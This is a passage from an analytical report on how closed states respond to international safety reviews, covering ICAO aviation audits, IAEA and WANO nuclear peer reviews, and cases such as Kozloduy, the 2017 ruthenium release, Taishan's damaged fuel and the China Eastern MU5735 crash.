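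Some of this is fair. A red flag with a standard text gives the public a poor idea of how many planes are affected, and the 19 governments that took the case to ICAO's Council had political as well as technical reasons. But auditors did not need to visit, because the breach was evident from a published decree, a minister's speech and the registers of Bermuda and Ireland. The old score is no defence either, because it measured how well Russia's system worked eight years earlier, before the government decided to override it.

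The case also shows that the warning is limited as a way to find hidden problems. ICAO confirmed an open breach and made it harder for other governments to ignore, but it uncovered nothing that Russia was hiding. Confirming and publicizing an open breach is useful, but much easier than finding a concealed fault.

Russia then paid to remove part of the problem, as its airlines began buying the aircraft from their owners through insurance settlements. Of the 745 planes on Bermuda's register in March 2022, 365 had left by January 2025, according to Meduza's *Russian airlines resolve dual registration issue for over 300 aircraft* (2025). Another 43 left that year, and 257 remained in December, according to www1.ru's *Russian airlines removed 43 aircraft from the Bermuda registry in 2025* (2026). The airlines would have had good reason to settle even without ICAO's flag, because owning a plane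 lets them fly it abroad without fear that the former owner will have it seized.

The purchases solve a legal problem, but sanctions still cut Russian airlines off from spare parts and Western maintenance. In October 2026 nearly a fifth of the planes at the largest airlines were out of service, about twice the normal share, and Moscow had proposed to lease aircraft with crews from Vietnam, according to Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (2026). Russia was willing to accept this damage, and the much smaller harm from ICAO's warning, for aims unrelated to aviation.

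Russian officials still want ICAO's approval. In 2025 Russia asked ICAO's Assembly to withdraw the resolution against it, and AVweb's *Russia ICAO Rejoin Bid Blocked* reports that it tried and failed to regain the Council seat it lost in 2022. But Dmitry Yadrov, the head of Russia's aviation agency, was unworried when reporters asked in September 2026 whether ICAO could close the country's skies. "They can only recommend," he replied, according to Vesti.az's *Росавиация* (2026).

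### North Korea: safer planes for foreigners

North Korea's state airline, Air Koryo, was on the first EU list in 2006. In 2010 the EU allowed it to fly to Europe again, but only with two fairly modern Russian-built Tu-204s, and a similar restriction was still in force in 2022.

Air Koryo had met foreign standards for the few aircraft that might need to land abroad, while keeping much older ones for other routes. The restriction protected European airports and passengers, but it gave the government little reason to improve the rest of the fleet, because the country has so few foreign visitors and international flights that it loses almost nothing from a ban. North Korea did agree to let ICAO publish a chart of its audit results, but poor results would hardly have hurt an airline with almost no customers who were choosing between airlines.

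### Do better scores mean fewer crashes?

ICAO argues that its audits have made flying safer. As evidence, it applied the lowest annual rate of fatal accidents from 1975 to 1999 to the traffic of later years, and found that the actual number of fatal accidents was well below the projection. The fall is real, but aircraft, navigation and pilot training improved over the same period, as ICAO partly acknowledges. ICAO also audited almost every country, so there is no large group of unaudited states for comparison.

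ICAO's figures on repeat audits are just as hard to interpret. Scores rose by an average of 20.76 points in 50 cases and fell by an average of 15.34 points in 39. ICAO sees this as a sign that audits improve oversight. That may be right, but a country can also score higher because it has learned how to answer the questions. And 39 declines in 89 cases is a lot when countries know the questions in advance.

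Wealth makes it hard to compare audit scores and accident rates between countries. Rich countries can afford well-paid inspectors, and they also have newer planes, better airports and more experienced pilots. They would probably have higher scores and fewer accidents even if audits did nothing. A study would have to compare countries with similar incomes, aircraft and traffic, or follow the same countries before and after a warning. A before-and-after comparison can also mislead, because a ban can reduce the number of flights, and with it the number of accidents, without making any flight safer.

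Most countries also have too few accidents to be judged individually. At the world average of two accidents per million departures, a country with 50,000 departures a year would expect one accident in ten years. Its regulator could become much better or worse in that time with no visible change in the accident record. Even Russia's advantage over the world average, 1.6 against 2.0, could disappear after a few more accidents. For small countries, the audit score may be the only regular measure of oversight available to outsiders, and they can't use accident figures to check whether it is reliable.

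## Why closed states admit reviewers and act on their advice

Thailand's military government rebuilt its aviation regulator while other countries were restricting Thai airlines. Nuclear reviews carry no such penalty, so governments that invite them usually have other motives. A government may need money or equipment, or hope to sell reactors, calm its neighbours or gain prestige. Its engineers may want to learn, and its leaders may want to know what their own officials are hiding. The motive matters because a minister who wants a certificate will prepare for a visit very differently from one who wants help.

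### Soviet-designed reactors and Western aid

After Chernobyl, Soviet officials had an urgent reason to learn from foreigners. In March 1987 ten American nuclear safety officials spent two weeks in the Soviet Union, the first visit by US experts to its nuclear facilities in ten years. One of them, Fred Bernthal, told reporters that the Soviets were studying the probability of accidents, centralising responsibility for safety and planning faster emergency control rods for Chernobyl-type reactors (*Soviets Seen Reassessing Nuclear Safety*, Los Angeles Times). In 1988 the Soviet government hosted its first OSART mission, at the Rovno plant in Ukraine.

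Countries with the oldest Soviet pressurised-water reactors, the VVER-440/230, needed more than advice, because the reactors' emergency cooling and containment could not cope with a large break in the main cooling pipes. In 1990 their governments asked the IAEA for help, and the agency set up a project to review all the reactors. The IAEA's *The extrabudgetary project on the safety of WWER-440/230 plants* (1991) put the cost at about $3 million for two years, but donors gave far less than the project needed. Spain pledged $300,000 on condition that the agency spent it on Spanish experts and equipment, so donors had commercial motives too.

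In June 1991 a team went to Kozloduy, on the Danube in Bulgaria, where four of these reactors supplied about a quarter of the country's electricity. The team found serious deficiencies in all 11 areas it reviewed, including badly trained operators, serious fire hazards, equipment in poor condition and a general lack of safety culture. The IAEA told the government that keeping the reactors running would be imprudent.

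The government accepted the findings but said that closing all four reactors at once would cause severe economic and social harm. The two sides agreed that Bulgaria would first restart the two newer reactors, which were already shut down for scheduled work, and then stop the two older ones for repairs. Bulgaria roughly followed this plan, according to INSP's *Kozloduy Operating History*, a record kept by an American aid programme. Reactor 4 restarted in August and reactor 3 in November, while reactor 1 stopped in September and reactor 2 in November.

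Money followed quickly. In July the European Communities set aside 11.5 million ECU (the forerunner of the euro) in emergency aid. They also planned to partner the plant with the French one at Bugey and to strengthen the Bulgarian regulator. In January 1993 Bulgarian officials reported a further grant of 24 million ECU from the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, on condition that Bulgaria closed all four reactors as early as possible. Bulgaria expected to close them by about 1998 if it could find the money to replace them.

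It kept the last two reactors running until the end of 2006 and spent heavily on them. The plant's managers estimated that safety improvements between 1991 and 2006 would cost more than 700 million euros. When IAEA experts returned, they concluded that reactors 3 and 4 could now withstand a break of any size in the main cooling pipes (IAEA 2002). This is much better evidence of a safer plant than a new manual would be, because the inability to withstand such a break had made the design so dangerous.

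Nuclear Engineering International reports that Bulgaria closed the reactors anyway, as a condition of joining the European Union. The promise of membership led to the closure after the reviewers' advice and a conditional grant had failed to. The case also shows a risk of tying aid to closure, because an operator that expects to lose its plant however well it responds has less reason to be frank with the next review team.

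Needing help does not always make a government more cautious. Armenia had shut its two Soviet-designed reactors after the 1988 earthquake, but then ran severely short of energy. In 1993 it asked the IAEA to help it restart them. The agency advised on earthquake risks and strengthening the regulator, and Armenia restarted one reactor in 1995. The reviewers probably made the restart safer, but the government had invited them to help it do something many foreigners opposed.

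### Were the reviews or the revolutions responsible?

The best-known case of a review leading to costly repairs in the Soviet bloc comes from Bulgaria, which was no longer closed in the sense used here when the IAEA team condemned Kozloduy. Its communist leader, Todor Zhivkov, had lost power in November 1989, and the country had held free elections the following June. By the time of the review, it had an opposition and a much freer press. The IAEA linked the requests for its help to "recent political changes in Eastern Europe".

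The new governments had other reasons to act. They wanted Western loans and eventually EU membership, and they could blame the state of the plants on their predecessors. An official who quoted criticism of Kozloduy in 1991 took much less risk than he would have five years earlier. Washington cites two IAEA officials who said that the new democracies, unlike the old centralised governments, saw a need for strong independent oversight by regulators.

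The Soviet Union is a better test, because it let foreign experts in before it let its own citizens speak freely. In November 1988, the same year the Rovno mission brought foreign specialists to a Soviet reactor, the physicist Andrei Sakharov complained to Mikhail Gorbachev that officials were obstructing the publication of a nuclear engineer's account of Chernobyl. His letter is in the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl*.

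It is harder to show that closed states act on foreign reviewers' advice than that they admit the reviewers. According to *Programs to Improve Nuclear Power Safety Around the World*, Russia's Kola and Novovoronezh plants had carried out most of the IAEA's advice on maintenance and testing by the mid-1990s. They had also improved their emergency plans and heated the reactor vessels to restore metal that radiation had made brittle. Kola still lacked a full simulator of its own, which limited operator training. But Russia then had a lively press and was receiving Western aid, so this is not clear evidence of how a closed state would act either.

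Russia and Bulgaria differed over closure. Reactor 4 at Novovoronezh, which the IAEA reviewed in the same project as Kozloduy, is still running. Russia never sought to join the EU, and the EU had no other way to make it close its old reactors. The fall of communism probably explains most of the sudden demand for reviews around 1990, and the prospect of EU membership explains the closures. The reviewers contributed by telling governments and donors which faults to fix first.

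### Rosatom's customers

Russia no longer needs Western money for its reactors, but it still invites reviewers. Rosatom both operates and exports reactors, and it has built or is building plants in Belarus, Turkey, Bangladesh, India and China. An importing government will want to know how similar reactors perform in Russia, and Rosatom's salespeople can answer by citing an international review.

Some of Russia's choices fit this motive. When the IAEA reviewed the headquarters of Rosenergoatom, Rosatom's operating company, the team also visited Balakovo, Kola and Smolensk. According to Rosatom's *Mission Complete*, these plants were chosen to feature three Russian reactor designs, and the company took three years to prepare for a visit of little more than two weeks. An OSART team later went to Novovoronezh to review reactor 6, whose design is the model for the plants in Turkey and Bangladesh.

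But the same team also looked at Novovoronezh's reactor 4, a design nobody would buy today, and Smolensk has Chernobyl-type reactors that Russia does not export. After an earlier OSART mission to Smolensk, the plant's managers asked the IAEA to come back in about 18 months to check their progress. A company that wanted only good publicity would have little reason to show foreigners its oldest designs. Old reactors need a lot of attention, and Russian engineers can learn from colleagues who run similar ones.

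Rosatom can also use a review in its publicity whatever the team finds. In *An OSART Mission Begins at Novovoronezh NPP to Assess Operational Safety*, it announced a team of 12 experts from eight countries, including Britain and France. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the team was made up of seven outside experts from Belarus, Brazil, China, Iran and South Africa, four IAEA staff and a Russian observer. The British and French members were presumably IAEA staff, and the working engineers from outside the agency all came from countries on fairly good terms with Russia.

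### Ostrovets and its neighbours

Belarus had a stronger reason than most countries to reassure foreigners. Its first nuclear plant is at Ostrovets, about 50 kilometres from Vilnius, the capital of Lithuania. Rosatom built the plant, largely with a Russian state loan. Lithuania called the plant a threat to national security and passed a law to keep its electricity out of the Lithuanian market.

Belarus responded by inviting a series of IAEA missions to review its regulator, emergency plans, protection against external hazards and the plant's readiness to operate. Although not an EU member, it also carried out the "stress tests" that the EU designed after Fukushima, and European regulators reviewed the results in 2018. These reviewers came from a group of governments that included Lithuania's, so Belarus accepted more critical visitors than Russia did at Novovoronezh.

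Lithuania was not reassured. It complained that Belarus had left the choice of site, Lithuania's main objection, out of the IAEA's review of external hazards. The host agrees the scope of an IAEA mission in advance and a neighbour had no way to add a topic, so the reviewers could do careful work without examining the disputed question. Neighbours could, however, bring a complaint under a UN treaty on cross-border environmental assessment, and in 2019 the parties to that treaty found that Belarus had not properly justified its choice of Ostrovets over other sites.

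Belarus connected its first reactor to the grid in November 2020, before the European reviewers had checked what it had done about their recommendations. It was willing to admit reviewers to reassure its neighbours, but not to delay the plant. Belarus also had little to gain from satisfying Lithuania, which had ruled out buying the electricity whatever the reviewers found.

### Barakah: a newcomer that paid for advice

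The United Arab Emirates could easily afford its nuclear plant at Barakah but had almost no one who knew how to run it. It bought four reactors from South Korea, hired a former American official to lead its regulator and repeatedly invited IAEA missions. Foreign cooperation was also a condition of getting the technology. In a 2009 agreement with the United States, the Emirates gave up uranium enrichment and the reprocessing of spent fuel, the two processes that can yield material for a bomb.

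The Emirates also accepted a costly delay. In 2017 the state nuclear company postponed the start of its first reactor, saying it needed more time for international assessments and operator training. The reactor did not start until 2020. The company might have had to wait for qualified operators even without the reviews, so we can't attribute the whole delay to them. Still, leaving a reactor idle while its staff prepared is stronger evidence of commitment to safety than the number of review missions.

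Concern for prestige probably also encouraged the Emirates to admit reviewers and act on their advice. Barakah was the first nuclear power plant in the Arab world, and an accident there would have embarrassed a government that presents itself to investors as modern and competent. The Emirates were also building an industry from nothing, so unlike governments with decades of secret history, they had no old plants to defend and few officials whose past mistakes a review could expose.

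### Iran and North Korea

Iran belongs to the IAEA, and Iranian experts have reviewed plants in Russia and Belarus. Iran hosted an OSART mission at Bushehr in 2018 but has stayed out of the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Its engineers can learn as much from these exchanges as engineers elsewhere. But Iran sells no reactors, and sanctions have kept it from much of the equipment and aid that Bulgaria received as a reward. Its neighbours across the Persian Gulf have good reason to worry about Bushehr, but they have had little to offer Iran in return for closer inspection.

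Iran also fears what visitors might pass on. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iranian officials accused the IAEA of helping to prepare the way for the attacks. The accusation concerned the agency's reports on Iran's nuclear material, not its safety missions, but a security service that expects an attack may see any foreign visitor to a reactor as a risk, whichever department they work for.

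North Korea left the IAEA in 1994 and is not listed as a member in the proceedings of the IAEA's safety culture conference. It uses its reactors at Yongbyon chiefly for its weapons programme and earns no foreign goodwill by running them safely. Of the motives that worked elsewhere, only the danger of an accident to its own people has much force there. Peer review depends on the host wanting something, and outsiders have found little to offer North Korea that it values more than secrecy.

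### Bad news and the ruler

Officials in closed states often hide safety problems from their leaders, and censorship makes those problems harder to discover. A plant director who reports a serious fault may lose his job, so he calls it minor, and his ministry has its own reasons to leave it out of the next report. In an open country the minister might still read about the fault in a newspaper, but where journalists can't investigate, the ruler may be among the last to learn that the plant is dangerous.

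*Media Freedom, Bureaucratic Incentives, and the Resource Curse* compares two ways a ruler can monitor officials. A secret service may collude with the officials it watches. Free media are harder to corrupt, but they also help citizens organise against the regime. A ruler with plenty of oil depends less on competent officials and so has less reason to take that risk. In a later paper on the same theory, *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media*, Egorov, Guriev and Sonin found that media were less free in oil-rich countries, especially non-democratic ones, even after allowing for lasting differences between countries.

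Autocracies appear to overstate their economic growth in official statistics. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared reported growth with satellite records of night-time light, which are hard for governments to fake, in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies, and he estimated that they overstated their yearly growth by about 35 per cent. At that rate, a government whose economy grew by 2 per cent would report 2.7 per cent. Researchers who let the relation between light and output vary by country have found much smaller overstatements, so the size is uncertain.

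A ruler may order inflated growth figures himself, but there is evidence that officials also mislead their superiors. Chinese provinces have misreported their growth. In 2007 Li Keqiang, then a provincial party secretary and later premier, reportedly told American diplomats that he relied on measures such as electricity use instead. Honest reporting can be very dangerous. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, the Soviet government executed the officials in charge of the 1937 census because it disliked the results.

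Martinez also found that autocracies avoided inflating figures that outsiders could check, such as foreign trade, and mainly inflated public investment and government spending (interview with the Harris School of Public Policy, 2022). Reviewers can therefore trust a record more if someone outside the host's control also holds it, such as a supplier's delivery note, than if only the host keeps it.

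A foreign review team could give a ruler a third source of information. Its members go home after a few weeks and owe nothing to the plant's managers, and the government can keep their report from the public. Such a review gives a ruler some of the benefit of a free press without the political risk. The oil-rich United Arab Emirates fits this idea fairly well, because its government restricts the media but has brought in many foreign experts to examine its nuclear industry.

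There is little direct evidence that any ruler has invited nuclear reviewers to check on officials, although leaders who distrust their officials are unlikely to say so. A leader with this motive would want short notice, private interviews with junior staff and a report sent straight to the top. Rosenergoatom spent three years preparing for its review, which suggests a different motive. WANO's reports are especially unlikely to help such a leader, because the managers who receive them may be the people withholding information from the minister.

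### Learning, peer pressure and public shame

Researchers have done little systematic work on how nuclear reviews influence governments, but they have studied corruption reviews more closely. The Working Group on Bribery, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), checks whether its members punish companies that bribe foreign officials. It had 44 members around 2020, including Russia. Teams from two other countries visit each member, and the group publishes its report even if the member objects.

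In 2015, a researcher approached 192 delegates and staff for a survey about the group, and 74 answered. About 76 per cent thought that the group put strong peer pressure on governments, but only 51 per cent thought that it created strong public pressure. Nearly 70 per cent said that it did a great deal to help members learn from one another. Nine in ten of the delegates who answered felt pressure to carry out its recommendations. These are the opinions of participants, who may overrate a process that takes up much of their time.

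The results in court were much weaker. Of the 44 members, 21 had never concluded a foreign bribery case. The number that Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, rated as active enforcers fell from seven to four between 2018 and 2020. In interviews, delegates said the pressure they felt in Paris often did not reach the finance ministry or the cabinet at home. Several said that nothing else achieved much without political will.

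Learning is the channel that depends least on publicity. An operator who learns from a Bugey engineer how to organise maintenance can use the knowledge even if no newspaper prints the report. But he also needs money, spare parts and a boss who lets him stop work. Prosecutors in the bribery group similarly complained that they had new skills but too few staff.

Peer pressure can also work in private, as long as the criticism reaches someone who cares about it and has the power to act. Delegates dreaded a repeat evaluation, which would take up months of officials' time. At Kozloduy, the IAEA's findings mattered because they reached governments and banks that could pay for repairs, and within weeks representatives of seven other countries were discussing them with Bulgaria. In a closed state, a confidential report that stays with the plant's director may do no more than embarrass him in front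 of a few foreign colleagues.

Public shame is the channel a closed state can most easily block at home. Even in open countries, delegates said, a bad report on bribery might attract little notice until a scandal broke, when reformers could use its recommendations, which were ready to put into law. People outside the government can't use a secret report this way, although officials who have read it may still use it after an accident. Chernobyl shows that rulers do care about their reputation among their own citizens. The CIA's *The Chernobyl' Accident* reports that, more than a year later, people were still criticising top officials for concealing the accident.

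Public reviews also depend on people who are free to talk to the reviewers. The UNCAC Coalition's *Paper on good practices of anti corruption monitoring mechanisms* (2026) reports that OECD and Council of Europe teams routinely consult civil society groups during their visits, and that the review for the Americas also publishes written statements from such groups. The UN's own anti-corruption review gives civil society a less clear role. A nuclear or AI review could formally adopt the better practice, but few independent groups in China or Belarus could safely take part.

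Shaming by foreigners can also backfire. Snyder (2019), in *Backlash against human rights shaming*, argues that people often take criticism from cultural outsiders as contempt and respond with anger, denial or evasion. In the UN's human rights reviews, governments criticise their strategic partners less often than their rivals, but they take a partner's criticism more seriously. So the managers at Novovoronezh may have listened more readily to Chinese and Iranian engineers than they would have to Americans. But the American government would have little reason to trust those engineers' praise.

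## What reviewers missed and how hidden failures came to light

Tokyo Electric, Japan's largest power company, falsified inspection records at three nuclear plants from the late 1980s through the 1990s. An IAEA team reviewed one of the three, Fukushima Daini, in 1992, but the public learned of the fraud only in 2002, after a former contractor complained to the government. Outsiders learned of serious problems in Russia and China from air filters, a supplier's letter and a flight recorder, again without the help of reviewers.

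### Six ways a review can fail

| How the review fails | A documented case |
|---|---|
| It leaves out a site or subject | The IAEA's 2009 review of Russia's nuclear regulator did not cover emergency preparedness |
| The host prepares the visit | Senior ICAO auditors rehearsed China's 2024 audit with the officials who were about to face it |
| Staff are afraid to speak | Russia's regulator punished individual workers for mistakes, which gave them a reason to hide errors |
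| Documents differ from practice | Tokyo Electric's records left out cracks that inspectors had found |
| The findings stay secret | China has published no final report on the crash of China Eastern flight MU5735 |
| The host restricts access in a crisis | The Russian-run Zaporizhzhia plant kept IAEA staff out of three reactor halls for about two weeks |

The effect of preparation is the hardest to document, because a visit staged well enough leaves no sign that anything was hidden. For example, there is no evidence that Rosenergoatom's long preparation for its IAEA review or China's rehearsal concealed a particular fault.

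Workers' fear of reporting mistakes and inspectors' reliance on paperwork are easier to study, because reviewers sometimes describe them. In November 2009 an IAEA team examined Rostechnadzor, Russia's nuclear regulator. According to its report, *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to the Russian Federation* (2009), Russian inspectors mostly checked documents and spent little time watching people work. One inspector had been at the Kalinin plant for 34 years, and the team worried that the regulator might not notice if such a person lost objectivity. When a plant broke the rules, Rostechnadzor tended to fine the workers involved or suspend their permits, and the reviewers warned that this discouraged people from telling managers about mistakes. The same penalties give workers little reason to tell foreign reviewers about them.

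The team found conditions in which a failure could easily stay hidden, though it found no particular hidden failure. That finding is useful to a government that wants to improve its regulator, but it mainly gives a suspicious neighbour a reason to look for other evidence.

Secrecy can also stop plants from learning from one another. WANO's *Industry Guideline Pre Operational Safety Reviews* (2025) says that companies that have not joined the association, including newcomers, cannot see its database of review results. The IAEA has a database of the OSART results that governments have released and shares it with anyone in the industry who asks, but new plants may not know that it exists.

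Reviewers can lose access even when nobody means to keep them out. During the pandemic, WANO reviewed reactor 6 at Tianwan, in eastern China, before it started up. World Nuclear News' *Pre-startup peer review conducted remotely at Chinese reactor* reports that local experts inspected the plant while WANO's experts took part remotely. This was better than no review, but a reviewer on a video link cannot easily walk into a workshop that nobody planned to show them.

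### Tokyo Electric's false records

In 1989 Kei Sugaoka, an American inspector working for General Electric, found cracks in a large metal part inside reactor 1 at Fukushima Daiichi. He later said his team had edited the cracks out of the inspection video at Tokyo Electric's request. An OSART team would have had trouble catching the edit, because OSART teams don't open reactors to compare the metal with the video.

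Sugaoka wrote to the Japanese government in 2000, after General Electric had laid him off. The regulator gave his name to Tokyo Electric and did not make the matter public until August 2002, when it announced 29 suspected cases of falsification. Investigators then found that staff had also pumped air into a reactor's containment, the shell meant to hold in radioactive material, so that it would pass a leak test.

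The company's chairman and president resigned as a result, and by April 2003 all 17 of its reactors had stopped for inspections. The governor of Fukushima delayed the restart of reactors in his prefecture. In 2004, after this and several other corporate scandals, Japan passed a law to protect whistleblowers.

Even so, the correction was slow and incomplete. In 2007 Tokyo Electric admitted many more cases, including one from 1978 in which a reactor had probably begun a chain reaction by accident while it was supposed to be shut down. In 2010 Japan's nuclear regulator was still part of the industry ministry.

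### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

On 2 October 2017 a laboratory in Milan reported that the air contained ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal produced by nuclear fission. The laboratory belongs to a monitoring network that European countries set up after Chernobyl. Within days, according to Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia* (2019), 27 other European countries had detected it. The levels were too low to harm the public, but they were the highest for this isotope in Europe since 1986.

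Scientists traced the cloud without visiting the plant they came to suspect. An accident at a working reactor would have released many radioactive elements, but the stations found only ruthenium, so the source was probably a plant that separates materials from used fuel. Stations in Romania took several readings a day, which let researchers track the cloud across the country from east to west. In *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*, Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues (2019) combined 1,100 air measurements with 200 fallout measurements and concluded that the release came from a reprocessing plant in the southern Urals, possibly Mayak.

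They also worked out that the fuel had left the reactor no more than two years earlier. Some stations had detected traces of ruthenium-103, which loses half its radioactivity every 39 days, while ruthenium-106 takes 372 days. Two years after fuel leaves a reactor, about a quarter of its ruthenium-106 remains but only about one part in 400,000 of its ruthenium-103. After four years, the usual minimum wait before reprocessing, there would have been far too little ruthenium-103 to detect.

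Mayak had a reason to use such fresh fuel. It had agreed to make an intensely radioactive source for a physics experiment in Italy, after a French plant had turned the job down. In December 2017 the experiment's leaders told colleagues that "unexpected problems occurred" while Mayak was purifying the material, according to an email Science News obtained for *How a 2017 radioactive plume may be tied to Russia*. Hopp, Zok and colleagues analysed a few billionths of a gram of ruthenium from an air filter in Vienna for *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* (2020). The isotope ratios matched used fuel from a type of Russian civilian reactor whose fuel Mayak routinely reprocesses, and did not match ruthenium from the production of plutonium for weapons.

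Peer reviewers had known only a little about Mayak. OSART missions and the Convention on Nuclear Safety deal with power plants, so neither covered it. The IAEA's 2009 team did visit the site while reviewing the regulator. It reported that Russia did not require periodic safety reviews of plants like Mayak and that no Russian body had the legal power to set new limits on their radioactive releases. Russia may have fixed these gaps by 2017, and fixing them might not have prevented the accident.

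The IAEA's response to the cloud depended on what governments chose to tell it. It asked its members for measurements and had collected about 400 when ASN, France's nuclear regulator, described the episode in *Ruthenium 106 in the ambient air in France*. The agency also asked 43 countries in the region about the release, and none reported an event that could explain it. Jean-Luc Lachaume, a French safety commissioner, thought the accident was probably a 4 or 5 on the agency's seven-level scale, on which Three Mile Island was a 5. But the agency does not rate an event until the country where it happened reports it.

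Russian officials disagreed with one another at first. The state weather service said in November that it had measured extreme levels of ruthenium in the Urals. The environment ministry publicly called this an "incompetent evaluation", according to The Moscow Times' *Radiation Levels Well Below Limits, Russian Agencies Say* (2017). A Russian nuclear institute then set up an international commission, which met in January and April 2018. Lachaume, who attended both meetings, told Physics Today that all the foreign members placed the source in the Mayak region and the Russian members dissented. European regulators asked for measurements on the site, but ENSREG's *2017: Release of Ruthenium-106* says the request "did not receive a positive answer".

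Leonid Bolshov, who chaired the commission, pointed out that soil samples from around Mayak showed little contamination. This is a fair objection, but a French organisation took eight samples just outside the restricted zone and found significant ruthenium in one, from the direction in which the cloud had probably travelled. Rosatom's defence is weaker. It told Science News that experts from an independent international inquiry had inspected Mayak in 2017 and found nothing, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that the commission first met in 2018, or with the rejected request for measurements.

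The evidence that the release came from Mayak is strong, but nobody outside Russia knows what broke. Physics Today mentions possibilities ranging from a pinhole in a pipe to a fire or explosion. Steinhauser said that the researchers wanted to learn lessons rather than assign blame. To learn those lessons, they would have needed to see the equipment and talk to the people who ran it.

### Damaged fuel at Taishan

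An OSART team visited Taishan, a new plant in southern China with two French-designed reactors, from 9 to 26 January 2017, according to the IAEA's *Operational Safety Review Team (Pre-OSART) Mission to Taishan Nuclear Power Plant* (2017). The team visited before the reactors started up, so it could not have seen the fuel problem that appeared later. China General Nuclear Power Group (CGN) owns most of the plant, and the French utility EDF owns 30 per cent.

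EDF has said it knew by October 2020 that radioactive gases were building up in the cooling water of reactor 1, a sign that the metal casing of some fuel rods had failed. The public found out in June 2021, when CNN obtained letters from Framatome, EDF's reactor-building subsidiary, to the US Department of Energy. Cohen reports in *Concerns over possible leak at nuclear plant in southern China* that Framatome warned of an "imminent radiological threat". Framatome wrote that the Chinese regulator had more than doubled the limit on gas release above which the reactor would have to shut down, and that the plant had reached 90 per cent of the new limit by 30 May.

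Framatome had a reason to stress the danger in its letters. Nuclear Engineering International notes that CGN was on an American trade blacklist, so Framatome needed a waiver to use American technical help at the plant. The US government could grant one on only two grounds, one of which was an "imminent radiological threat". American officials did not think the plant was in crisis. CNN's article described China's regulator, the NNSA, as a military nuclear body, apparently confusing it with an American agency with the same initials.

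Others were much calmer. Framatome publicly called the problem a "performance issue", according to Roxburgh (2021), and EDF confirmed the build-up of gas. The IAEA contacted its Chinese counterpart and said it had no indication of a radiological incident, DW reported. Two days after CNN's story, China's environment ministry said that about five of the reactor's more than 60,000 fuel rods were damaged. It denied that the NNSA had raised any limit on radiation outside the plant, and said the regulator had approved a separate limit on gas inside the cooling circuit.

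In July EDF said publicly that it would have shut the reactor down if it had been in France. CGN stopped it eight days later and restarted it in August 2022. The publicity may have hastened the shutdown, although CGN could have made the same decision anyway as the fuel got worse.

The IAEA's reports on Chinese regulation include no hard case like this one, in which the operator of a prestigious state plant wanted to keep it running and the regulator had to decide how much damage to tolerate. The NNSA made an ordinary technical decision if the ministry's account is right, but it loosened a safety limit for the operator's convenience if Framatome's letter is right. Outsiders could settle the matter by comparing the old and new limits with the regulator's reasons for the change, but China has not given them the information they need.

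### China Eastern flight MU5735

On 21 March 2022 a China Eastern Boeing 737 flying from Kunming to Guangzhou dived almost vertically into a hillside, killing all 132 people on board. ICAO's rules call for a public final report within a year if possible and, failing that, a statement on each anniversary. More than four years after the crash, as Regan reported for CNN, China's aviation authority had still not explained what caused the dive. According to Bloomberg's *Fatal 2022 China Plane Crash Points to Deliberate Fuel Cutoff* (2026), the authorities withheld the final report on national security grounds.

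The United States also had a copy of the evidence. The plane was American-built, so the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in the investigation and recovered data from the damaged flight recorder in its laboratory. American law forbids the NTSB to release material about a foreign investigation until the final report appears or two years have passed. The NTSB published what it had in May 2026, in response to a freedom of information request.

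The data show that the fuel switches for both engines moved to the cutoff position while the plane was cruising at 29,000 feet, and that the engines then slowed. A pilot has to pull each switch up before moving it, so an accidental knock is unlikely to have moved them (Malay Mail, 2026). Chen and Broderick report in *NTSB Documents Shed Light On China Eastern Crash* that the NTSB's analysis identified no technical fault that would explain the crash.

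Jeff Guzzetti, a former American accident investigator, told The New York Times that the dive was intentional (*Data suggest struggle in cockpit before deadly China Eastern plane crash*, republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He thought the jerky movement of the control wheels suggested two people fighting over them. John Cox, a retired airline pilot, agreed that the commands came from the cockpit but said the evidence of a struggle was "not overwhelming or totally conclusive". The recorder lost power at about 26,000 feet, and nobody has released the recording of the pilots' voices. The data make a mechanical failure unlikely but don't show who moved the switches or why.

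ICAO's audit covers accident investigation, but it did little to penalise this silence. China scored 90 per cent in April 2024, when the report on its deadliest air disaster in decades was already a year overdue. The score combines hundreds of answers, so one unpublished report may barely change it. If a pilot did bring the plane down, airlines elsewhere would want to know what his employer knew about his health and state of mind. China has said only that the crew passed their medical checks that day.

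### IAEA staff at Zaporizhzhia

IAEA staff arrived at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in September 2022, six months after Russian forces seized it. They came to monitor safety during the war, not to carry out a peer review, but like peer reviewers they depended on the people who controlled the site.

In July 2023 Ukraine said that Russia had put explosives on the roofs of two reactor buildings. Commercial satellite images showed unidentified objects on one roof. IAEA staff asked to go up and waited about a month for permission. They saw no explosives, but the delay had left plenty of time to remove any that had been there.

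The restrictions tightened that winter. In January 2024 the IAEA reported that its staff had been unable to enter the halls of reactors 1, 2 and 6 for two weeks. It was the first time the plant had refused them entry to the hall of a reactor in cold shutdown. From February the plant also barred workers who had refused to sign contracts with its Russian operator. Many of them knew the reactors well, and some might have spoken more frankly to foreigners than the colleagues who stayed.

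Power losses were much harder to hide. The plant needs outside power to cool its fuel, and its main lines run into territory that Ukraine controls, so Ukraine's grid operator can tell when a line fails. In September 2025 Zaporizhzhia lost all outside power for about a month and relied on diesel generators. Ukraine, Russia and the IAEA all confirmed this but disagreed on the cause. IAEA staff living nearby also failed to establish what started a fire in one of the plant's cooling towers in August 2024. Being on site let them describe the damage, but they could not investigate freely enough to say who was responsible.

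### Evidence the host does not control

Evidence from outside the country makes a review more credible, because the host government risks getting caught if it lies. A government that decides which rooms reviewers enter still cannot stop the wind from carrying ruthenium to Romania, and it has little control over a letter in a French company's files or a data file in Washington.

But such evidence usually appears only after something has gone wrong. Other countries cannot detect from afar that a plant is skipping tests or frightening its staff, and Tokyo Electric's cracked metal set off no detector. Even the damaged fuel at Taishan became known internationally through a letter, not through monitoring stations abroad. A lack of alarms is therefore weak evidence of good practice, and reviewers still need to look for problems before they cause an accident.

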